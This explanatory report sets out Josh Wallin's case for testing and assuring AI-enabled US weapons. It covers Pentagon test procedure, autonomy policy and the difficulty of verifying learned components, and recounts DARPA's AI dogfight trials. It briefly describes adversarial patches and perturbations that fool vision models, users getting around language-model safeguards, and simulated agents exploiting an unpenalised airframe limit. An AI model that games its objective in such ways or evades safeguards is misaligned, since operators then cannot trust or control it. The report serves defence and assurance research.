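# Josh Wallin's case for safety assurance of AI-enabled weapon systems

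## Wallin's position and how the United States tests weapons

Josh Wallin, a computer scientist and defence researcher, argues that the US military can field weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) both quickly and safely, provided it changes how it specifies, tests and maintains them. His argument centres on assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will behave as intended in its intended use. Wallin considers assurance a requirement for fielding such weapons, and says the work must continue throughout a system's life, from the first design to the last software update.

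Wallin's argument concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The department has tested weapons for decades and has an elaborate procedure for it. In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Wallin credits it with a long record of fielding advanced technology successfully, but gives two reasons why AI makes that record harder to maintain. It is hard to explain why an AI system chose one course of action over another, and the system's behaviour depends heavily on the data developers used to train it.

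### Career and main works

Wallin has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and Spanish from Iowa State University and a master's in computer science from Northeastern University. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he was an engineering intern at NASA and Collins Aerospace and a software engineer at the publisher John Wiley & Sons. He then held a fellowship on the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior U.S. military officer, and assessed how new technologies would affect the future force. He is now a fellow in the CNAS Defense Program, where he works on the testing and verification of safety-critical AI. He held that post in April 2026, when CNAS's *The Role of AI in the War against Iran* (2026) announced a BBC appearance.

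Wallin makes the case for assurance mainly in three publications. Wallin and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the first, a 2023 article on the safety of AI-enabled weapons for the legal and security site Lawfare. Wallin alone wrote the other two, both CNAS reports. *Safe and Effective*, published on 13 March 2025, addresses how the Pentagon can ensure that AI and autonomous systems are "both reliable and aligned with U.S. military policy ..." (CNAS, 2025). *Lessons in Learning*, published on 8 May 2025, covers the narrower question of how autonomous systems from different developers can operate safely together (CNAS, 2025).

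### The terms, applied to one gun

The Phalanx is a useful example for explaining the terms used in weapons testing. It is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for targets, determines which ones threaten the ship, tracks them and fires, while a sailor watches and can stop it.

Suppose the navy orders an improved Phalanx under a contract that requires it to hit a missile of a stated speed at a stated distance. Verification means checking that the gun meets that specification. Validation means checking that it serves its purpose, which is to keep the ship from harm. If the specification is wrong, a gun can pass verification and fail validation. For example, it might break up the missile at exactly the required distance, but the fragments could still tear into the hull.

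In test and evaluation, a test measures performance, and an evaluator judges what the result means for the gun's use. Suppose the crew fires at 20 target drones and hits 18. If the trials are independent, that result is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true hit rate between about 68 and 99 per cent. If all 20 drones flew alone in clear weather, the result does not establish how the gun would perform against two missiles that arrive together in rain. The evaluator has to decide whether such evidence is enough to send the ship to sea, or which further trials would make it enough.

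The terms "autonomous" and "AI-enabled" also mean different things. An autonomous system carries out a task without continuous human control. The Phalanx has done this in automatic mode since 1980. It doesn't need machine learning because engineers can write down the rules by which it identifies a threat, such as how fast an object is moving and whether its path leads to the ship. An AI-enabled system uses AI to perform some function, whether or not the system acts without an operator. If the navy added a camera and an image recogniser trained on thousands of photographs to tell drones from birds, but switched the gun to manual so that a sailor read the recogniser's output and decided on every shot, the gun would be AI-enabled but no longer autonomous. If the recogniser's output triggered the gun directly, the gun would be both.

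The difference matters in practice because US policy identifies autonomous weapons by what they do, regardless of how their software was developed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, as in the war with Iran. When a person then chooses the target, the warfare is AI-enabled but does not involve an autonomous weapon, so the special rules for autonomous weapons do not apply. In July 2026, Just Security complained that people routinely conflate the official categories, which could lead to "dangerous oversights in deployment."

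### From developmental testing to sustainment

An American weapon ordinarily goes through developmental testing, operational testing, fielding and sustainment, in that order, though the stages overlap.

The contractor that builds the weapon and the programme office, the government team that manages the purchase, carry out developmental testing. They test components first and then the whole weapon, mostly under controlled conditions, to find faults and verify the design against its specification. For the Phalanx, they would test the radar on a bench, then the gun on a range.

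In operational testing, ordinary service members use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as safety and budgets allow. Each service has an agency for this that is independent of the programme office; the navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force. For major programmes, US law bars the contractor's employees from taking part in these tests except in roles they would also fill in war, because crews must be able to use the weapon without its designers' help. At this stage, sailors would run the Phalanx aboard a moving ship against several targets at once. Most of the evidence for validation comes from operational testing.

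Acquisition officials then decide whether to buy the weapon in quantity. If they buy it, the service issues it to its units, which is called fielding. Sustainment covers everything afterwards, including repairs, spare parts, training and software updates, often for decades. The programme office remains responsible, and the service's test agency may run further trials when the weapon changes.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' own testers. Congress created the post in 1983 because many legislators doubted that the services would judge their own programmes candidly. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The services run the trials, while the director's staff approve the test plans for major programmes, observe the tests, and judge independently whether the testing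 was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. By law, a major programme cannot move from small initial batches to full production until the director has reported. The director has no veto, so officials may go ahead with a weapon after a bad report, but Congress will have been informed.

Wallin objects that much of this happens too late. He argues in *Safe and Effective* that errors cost least to find and correct early in development, and that assurance cannot be the job of one part of the organisation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about weapons in general. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the GAO compared Pentagon-wide test policies with leading practices in product development: involving testers early, testing in repeated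 rounds, using digital twins (detailed computer models of a physical system that engineers keep up to date) and collecting users' feedback throughout. It found the policies "not fully consistent" with these practices and made 13 recommendations. So at least part of the weakness Wallin describes predates AI and would need fixing even without it.

### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the director's office. His memorandum limited the office to 46 people (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive). Press reports at the time said it had 94. Hegseth cited an internal review that had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, which in his view hindered the rapid delivery of good weapons to the troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

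The order left the director's legal duties in place, since only Congress can change those. Whether the smaller office can carry them out depends on how much of the earlier work was redundant and how many programmes it still oversees. If the list of programmes stays the same, going from 94 people to 46 roughly doubles each person's load. The timing is awkward for Wallin's case because *Safe and Effective*, published ten weeks earlier, recommends more contact between testers, developers and operators, beginning sooner and lasting longer, which would take more of the testers' time.

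### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets extra rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original and is now Wallin's colleague at CNAS, calls the 2023 version the first major update (Scharre, 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*).

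The directive applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) finds only a small change in the wording of the first definition between the directive's two versions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must put hardware and software through rigorous verification and validation, and testers must try the system in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions from the operator. Testers must check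 again for unintended behaviour after later changes to the system. The department's written policy therefore already accepts that testing continues after fielding, and Wallin's contribution concerns how to do it, through metrics, shared tools, people and early access.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before development begins. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in this group. Several categories are exempt, including weapons under human supervision that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack. The Phalanx is one such weapon, so a new gun of its type could skip the senior review, but it would still have to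 meet the testing requirements. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. In June 2026 a Pentagon official wrongly cited it as support when telling NOTUS that established policies included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had corrected the same error before the 2023 revision, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text did not add it. The directive is meant to regulate weapons that select and engage targets unaided, and testing them is very important because there may be no person to catch a mistake at the moment of firing.

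The directive also ties AI in weapons to the department's principles for responsible AI and to its plan for carrying them out. That plan is behind schedule. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO findings that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026 and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

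### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised text had become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version was still the latest public one. The department may have issued a new version without publishing it, but outsiders don't know what it would require of testers.

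The memorandum names assurance as one of four pillars of policy, alongside an instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but doesn't specify which barriers are unnecessary. It calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification across the national security agencies, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence chief 120 days to submit standard methods for this work, including methods for sustaining high-security systems after delivery. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

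It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A navy can establish the reliability of a Phalanx by listing the conditions and testing a sample of them. Robustness would also include performance against a swarm of cheap drones that nobody anticipated when writing the list, and no finite set of trials can cover every unanticipated circumstance.

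Reactions to the order differed on how far to trust the department. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn of the risks of a rapid update, and asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written the current text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but they can only act on those reasons if someone has found out whether the weapons do work. Horowitz's confidence therefore depends on much of the testing capacity that Gallego is worried about.

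Congress may settle some of this through legislation. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give testers evidence from weapons already in service. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. Also in 2026, the Pentagon proposed cutting the director's budget by two-thirds.

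## Why learned components are hard to verify

Wallin's case for new ways of testing applies mainly to learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. One example is the image recogniser that the navy might add to the Phalanx to tell drones from birds. Wallin gives several reasons why the recogniser would be hard to verify. Most concern the component itself, and one concerns the specification testers would check it against.

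### What engineers cannot foresee

Engineers who write ordinary software know its rules, so they can predict roughly what it will do and test the places where the rules might go wrong. Wallin and Reddie (2023) argue in *Time to Act* that this is much harder with AI because of corner cases, unusual situations in which a system behaves unexpectedly. Testers struggle to predict these cases, so they struggle to include them in a test plan. Wallin doesn't expect any test programme to find them all. "There are always going to be edge cases," he said at the launch of *Safe and Effective*, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

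Unexpected behaviour is harder to locate in advance in learned components than in ordinary software or aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published a month before Wallin's report, illustrates the difference with an example from flight. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly over most of its range of speeds, but engineers know from physics that it may change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there. For most learned components, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes will be, and failures can be scattered among ordinary inputs. Standard test designs sample a range of conditions on the assumption that performance changes gradually between them, so they tend to make a learned component look more predictable than it is. The department therefore wants testers to measure average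 and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers would search for failures, using each result to choose the next input.

The recogniser's behaviour also depends on its training data, and data that accurately represents the world can train it poorly. Suppose that one in every thousand flying objects near the ship is a drone. On a representative set of photographs, a recogniser that always answers "bird" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but never detects a drone. The Department of Defense says that representative data may be counterproductive when a mission depends on very rare events. Developers can add synthetic pictures of drones, but testers must then establish that these resemble real drones in every feature the recogniser uses, including features that people do not notice.

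Finally, a learned component does not show why it produced a given output. If the drones in the training photographs all flew against clear sky and the birds all flew over water, the recogniser may have learned to classify backgrounds. It could then pass every trial that repeats the pattern but fail to recognise a drone flying low over water. Testers can try only a small share of possible situations, so they need to know whether the recogniser was right for a reason that will hold in the others. The guidebook recommends that contracts provide for diagnostic instruments inside the system, and that the services consider keeping them after fielding. Operators also need explanations to decide when to trust the system.

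### Machine vision under attack

Opponents create some corner cases deliberately. In 2023, Wallin and Reddie cited language models whose users had found ways around the safeguards, and image recognisers that unexpected or malicious inputs could mislead. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) traces the problem to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel an image with high confidence. Other researchers found that an image designed to fool one model often fools others, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target model.

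Defences have improved since then, but they do not remove the weakness. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied software that detects cars from above. The attacker designs a single pattern on a computer, prints it and lays it on a car's roof so that the detector misses the car. The researchers' defence blacks out the background in the training images and pastes random patterns onto the cars, which pushes the detector to rely on features of the car itself, even when part of it is covered. They measured the detector's confidence that a car was present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, confidence was up to 0.32 higher with their defence than with leading earlier defences, and physical tests with printed patterns confirmed the improvement. Without an attack, confidence with their defence stayed above 0.90.

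Wang and colleagues worked with fewer than 1,000 labelled training images, because people have to label each site's images by hand. A military developer may have the same difficulty with an enemy vehicle that few people have photographed.

Training a classifier to resist attack also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers that developers had hardened by training them on deliberately altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust classifier was right on 93.6 per cent of normal images and 75.28 per cent of attacked ones, while the best ordinary classifier was right on 99.5 per cent of normal images. On ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand categories, the 30 hardened models averaged 46.69 per cent accuracy under attack, even though the attacks changed each pixel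 by less than 2 per cent of its full range.

Neither study tested a weapon. Bunzel's models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better, and a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar watching the same target. There is also less research on detection from above than from the ground, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls overhead detectors a "relatively underexplored attack surface". Still, the results support Wallin and Reddie's premise. Three years after their article, researchers can reduce the effect of malicious inputs on machine vision but cannot eliminate it, and a navy that makes its recogniser more resistant to such inputs may have to accept more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

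### How many trials are enough

A short calculation shows how far testing alone can go. Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a component with a failure rate of exactly *p* would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

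(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, *n* is just over 298, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 per cent they need 2,995, and for 0.01 per cent they need 29,956. If one trial fails, they need 473 trials in total to show a rate below 1 per cent.

Engineers in other fields already work with targets of this size. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces the scale of safety integrity levels, which grades equipment by how often it may fail when needed. Level 2 allows a failure rate between 0.1 and 1 per cent, level 3 between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, and level 4 less than 0.01 per cent. Testers could therefore reach the threshold for level 2 with 299 trials without a failure, and for level 3 with 2,995. A navy can show a recogniser 2,995 photographs in minutes, but it could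 hardly afford to fire a gun at 2,995 target drones.

The result holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose the recogniser passes 299 trials, all in clear weather, and the ship then spends a tenth of its time in fog, where the recogniser fails 20 per cent of the time. Its overall failure rate is at least 2 per cent, even if it never makes a mistake in clear weather.

Retraining weakens the evidence further. When developers train the recogniser on new pictures, it may behave differently on any input, including those it handled correctly before. Unless they can show that the earlier results still hold, they have to start the trials again. They can't correct the mistakes and repeat the same 299 trials, because a pass would mainly show that they had fixed known failures. John Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence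 Center, said at the launch of Wallin's report that updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years". At one update a day, running 299 new trials for each update would require 8,970 trials in a 30-day month.

The calculation fails against an adversary because it assumes that inputs arrive at random, while an opponent chooses them. If one pattern in a million defeats the recogniser, 299 random trials will almost certainly miss it, and testers will correctly conclude that random inputs cause failure less than 1 per cent of the time. But an opponent who finds that pattern and paints it on every drone can raise the failure rate to nearly 100 per cent.

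### The specification problem

Testers also need to know what a failure is before they can count failures. With a missile, they can see whether the gun hit it. Broader goals raise what Wallin and Reddie call a "specification problem", the difficulty of turning a high-level goal into precise rules that limit what a system may do. They consider it especially hard for fairness and compliance with international law, which lack common mathematical definitions. The law of war, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The two have no common unit of measurement, and the judgement depends on what the commander knew at the time. Testers can check that a weapon stays inside a boundary or holds its fire near a listed hospital, but a weapon that passes every such check could still carry out an unlawful attack.

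In his report for CNAS, Wallin proposes that the offices in charge of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's policy on the ethical use of AI, work with engineers to turn its principles into performance parameters. His example is "equitability". Computer scientists have written several precise definitions of fairness, but these can conflict.

An equitability metric for a recogniser that flags military vehicles in aerial images might require that the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags be the same in every district. The table gives invented figures for two districts with 1,000 vehicles each. In both, the recogniser flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and 5 per cent of civilian ones.

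| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 900 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 73% |

The recogniser meets the metric exactly, and a civilian driver runs the same risk of a false flag in both districts. But a commander who acts on a flag would be wrong a third of the time in the north and nearly three-quarters of the time in the south. To reduce the share of wrong flags in the south to a third while still finding the same 18 military vehicles, the recogniser could wrongly flag only nine civilian vehicles. That is less than 1 per cent of them, so the false-flag rates would no longer match. Whoever writes the metric has to choose whether "equitable" means equal false-flag rates or equal shares of wrong flags. Both meanings are reasonable, but neither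 covers what happens to a driver after the flag. A numerical metric is still more useful than the word "equitable" alone, because critics can see what it leaves out.

A poor metric can make a system worse. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the contractor only for detecting attacks, training will reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms, possibly until no unit can use the detector. In its guidebook, the department names four principles (responsible, traceable, reliable and governable) but acknowledges that measures for them "are not well established".

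"Equitable" is missing from that list, although it was one of the five principles the department adopted in 2020. Hegseth later rejected it, saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI" in a January 2026 speech recorded in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In a memorandum that month, he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a main criterion for buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes the objection that it is unclear what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first. The specification problem is the same under the new term. A recogniser's error rate in each district would be worth measuring under either policy, since it would show where the recogniser is less accurate.

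### Which systems need the extra work

Testing of this kind is expensive, so the Pentagon has to decide where to require it. Wallin recommends that it list the characteristics that cause new problems for assurance and maintenance, rather than start from a definition of AI, because a definition broad enough to be complete would also include older applications that testers understand well. The Pentagon could then use the list to identify projects early, when extra money and oversight can still prevent costly mistakes.

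Similarly, the guidebook's glossary directs testers to computations that are opaque to users, inherently unpredictable, sensitive to small changes in input or dependent on training data. It does not attempt a rigorous definition of AI. For testers, AI that follows human-written rules is "just software". Wallin's proposal would give purchasing officials a comparable list to act on before a system reaches the testers.

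Officials can apply such a list only if they know what is inside the system. Suppose a subcontractor replaces the Phalanx's rule-based tracking software with a learned component during a routine update and tells nobody. The navy would repeat its old tests, which are designed for software that behaves smoothly, and could miss failures between the test points. Wallin calls this "hidden AI". He wants contracts to require suppliers to state which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns. This is in slight tension with his advice not to rely on suppliers' own reports to identify AI systems, because the disclosures would also be suppliers' reports. However, a contract would let the government penalise a supplier for a false disclosure, provided someone checks it.

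The Department of Defense guidebook goes further and discusses access to training data, models and development records. Contractors may regard these as valuable intellectual property, so the guidebook suggests that officials sometimes invite bids with different levels of disclosure. They could then weigh the price of the information against the testing it would save. The department can impose standard terms, and its January 2026 AI strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services, as Defense One (2026) reported. But that clause governs what the military may do with a model and does not require the supplier to reveal anything about it.

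Wallin also worries about too much testing. At the launch, he said that an AI tool for personnel administration should face very different tests and criteria from a weapon, and he feared delay "because we're lumping everything together". His list of characteristics would not prevent this by itself, because a program that sorts leave requests may be just as opaque, and just as dependent on its training data, as one that sorts drones from birds. Officials also have to consider how much harm a failure would do, since a clerk can correct a mistaken refusal of leave the next morning.

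### Old standards or new methods

Some safety engineers dispute Wallin's premise that AI needs new methods of assurance. Brown and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, a security firm's submission to the White House science office, describe AI as an extension of ordinary software, with no unique components that would justify a general licensing scheme. They would keep the methods that already govern aircraft and nuclear plants. These methods require the developer to write a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. Assessors examine how the developer built the system, using standards such as DO-178C for airborne software or UL 4600 for autonomous products, and then examine the product independently. The developer must also define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Like Wallin, Brown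 and Khlaaf think the full process is too rigorous for low-stakes uses.

In a later paper, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, give a political reason to distrust claims that AI is novel. They argue that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with loosely defined substitutes, such as general tests of a model's capabilities, and that this lowers the thresholds a military system must meet. Officials who accept that AI is too new for the old rules may approve it under weaker ones. This criticism does not apply to Wallin, who asks for more evidence, but others could use his premise to argue for requiring less evidence.

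The old standards establish what a developer has to prove, but some of the usual evidence means little for a learned component. DO-178C relies partly on coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests exercise. Coverage is useful for rule-based software because an untested line may contain an untested decision. But a neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a test on one photograph can exercise nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish limits on a program's behaviour, could fill some of the gap, but in February 2025 the Pentagon's guidebook described their application to machine learning as largely a matter for research. Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures.

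*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, found the basic principles of systems engineering "equally applicable to AI". It also listed major differences that call for a new approach to parts of testing, including the central role of data, continual change after fielding, and attacks on models. These findings support both Wallin's claim that testers need new techniques and Brown and Khlaaf's claim that the safety case can remain the framework for those techniques.

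One of the more promising techniques, runtime assurance, is an old idea. Engineers pair a learned component with a simpler, more dependable alternative, and a monitor switches to the alternative when the learned component appears unreliable. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes runtime assurance among its test methods. In fog, a monitor on the Phalanx could switch from the recogniser back to the rules on speed and path. Testers would have to show that the monitor detects the fog and switches in time, and that the old rules are good enough in those conditions. This can be easier than proving the recogniser safe everywhere, but it requires an acceptable alternative. If a recogniser must tell an ambulance from an army truck, there may be no adequate simple rule, and the only safe fallback may be to hold fire.

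## Simulation, operators and trust

Even a sound learned component is useless to the military if the people who work with it switch it off. Wallin's most concrete example is a series of dogfights (close-range battles between fighter aircraft) that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged between AI and human pilots, first in simulation and then in the air. By his account, test pilots in flight rejected some of the behaviour that had impressed developers in simulation.

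### The simulated contests

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI that fighter pilots would trust. To prepare for it, the agency held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams wrote programs, called agents, that each flew a simulated F-16 without human help. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built one simulation for all the teams and supplied practice opponents. The most advanced opponent used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually shifts to actions that bring more reward. It trained against a pool of earlier versions of itself, and whenever the newest version won often enough, a copy was added to the pool.

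On the final day, in August 2020, Lockheed Martin's agent beat PhysicsAI's by 13 kills to 2, and the agent of Heron Systems, a newcomer to defence work, beat Aurora's by 17 to 2. Heron's agent then beat Lockheed's by 16 to 4 and won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger. It relied on fast, very accurate gun attacks from the front as the two aircraft first met. Banger flew much as F-16 pilots normally do, and survived those opening passes only in the fifth fight.

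If the fights were independent, five wins in a row show at the 95 per cent confidence level only that the agent would win more than about 55 per cent of such fights against that pilot. DeMay and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents had "perfect state information". The simulation gave them the opponent's exact position and motion, which a real aircraft has to estimate from its sensors.

### The move to a real aircraft

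DARPA conducted the live flights in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew the jet against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results.

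According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the early rules did not penalise an agent for overloading the airframe, a limit any pilot would know about. Engineers added that constraint before the live flights. Some of the simulated advantage may therefore have come from manoeuvres that would have broken the aircraft.

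In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Officials have kept the win rate secret.

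### Two accounts of the pilots' reaction

Wallin told the story at the April 2025 launch of *Safe and Effective*. He said many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers were reasons for the test pilots to "shut off the autonomy and kill the test right from the beginning", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Official accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Kohler writes that test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron told reporters that the crews never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to them. Perhaps the officials meant only that no emergency forced a pilot to take over, in which case pilots may still have chosen to end some tests. A test could also end automatically. The Air Current describes "safety trips" on the X-62A that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects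 the experimental software, steadies the jet and gives control to the safety pilot.

The closest public support for Wallin comes from Shield AI, one of the developers. In its *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer recalls that pilots on early flights found the AI too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance, the engineers added it to the training, and precision and safety improved in the next tests. This is good evidence that pilots objected to learned behaviour and that developers changed it, but the claim that pilots repeatedly stopped tests because of it relies on Wallin's account alone.

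### What the later flights added

The Air Force has kept using the X-62A to narrow the gap between simulation and flight. In September 2024 it tested software that keeps an aircraft within set limits by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, which is gentler than a safety trip. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew the aircraft throughout, so the result does not show how well the software would restrain an AI pilot.

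Have Remy, a project flown in autumn 2025, taught agents to evade missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin through the year, and their engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real flight would fall within the range. At least five agents then flew the X-62A against simulated missiles. Most of their manoeuvres were familiar, but to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose over, making the crew float out of their seats, a flight test engineer told Aerospace America. The participants concluded that the training had carried over to real flight. They did not set out to test whether the unusual manoeuvres worked better than the familiar ones.

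*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that agents using a live infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times over eight flights in April 2026. Using real sensor data addressed part of the problem with the 2020 contest, but the target Lockheed described was a T-38 trainer. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot expects air combat software to need "far more challenging environments" than the ACE flights, with several aircraft and incomplete information.

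### Trust that matches reliability

Trustworthiness is how dependably a system does its job in given conditions. Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness, so the operator relies on the system where it does well and takes over where it does badly.

A pilot can trust the agent too little or too much. The pilot might reject the left turn that began with a bank to the right, even though it would have defeated the missile, or accept a smooth, familiar turn from an agent that had misread the missile's position. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, warn of both errors. They think the way to avoid them is to test systems realistically, expose their failures and state their limits.

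Some invented figures show how much calibration can matter. Suppose an agent evades 95 per cent of missiles in clear air but 60 per cent in cloud, while a pilot evades 80 per cent in either, and that four in five attacks happen in clear air. With the same agent, a pilot who always relies on it survives 88 per cent of attacks, one who never does survives 80 per cent, and one who uses it in clear air but takes over in cloud survives 92 per cent.

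Trust is harder to measure than kills. For the ACE programme, test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses while an agent handled the dogfight and they managed the wider battle. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, by Smith and Schnell, reports research partly funded by DARPA, in which adding an "attention calibration system" raised pilots' task performance and trust and reduced their mental workload. The better performance is more reassuring than the higher trust, because more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. Questionnaires may not show whether they had. In an army report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) call it unclear how closely the trust people report matches their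 actual use of automation. The Pentagon set up a centre in 2023 to develop better measures, and an army laboratory has been working on standards for AI-enabled armaments, as Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*.

### Wallin's remedies

In *Safe and Effective*, Wallin recommends placing operators with developers early in a programme. Shield AI's gunshot problem shows how this could save time. Fighter pilots commonly know the rule about closing speed, so a pilot working with the engineers when they designed the rewards might have supplied it before the first flight. Have Remy came close to this arrangement, although its operators were test pilots and engineers, who are more used to experimental aircraft than a front-line squadron would be.

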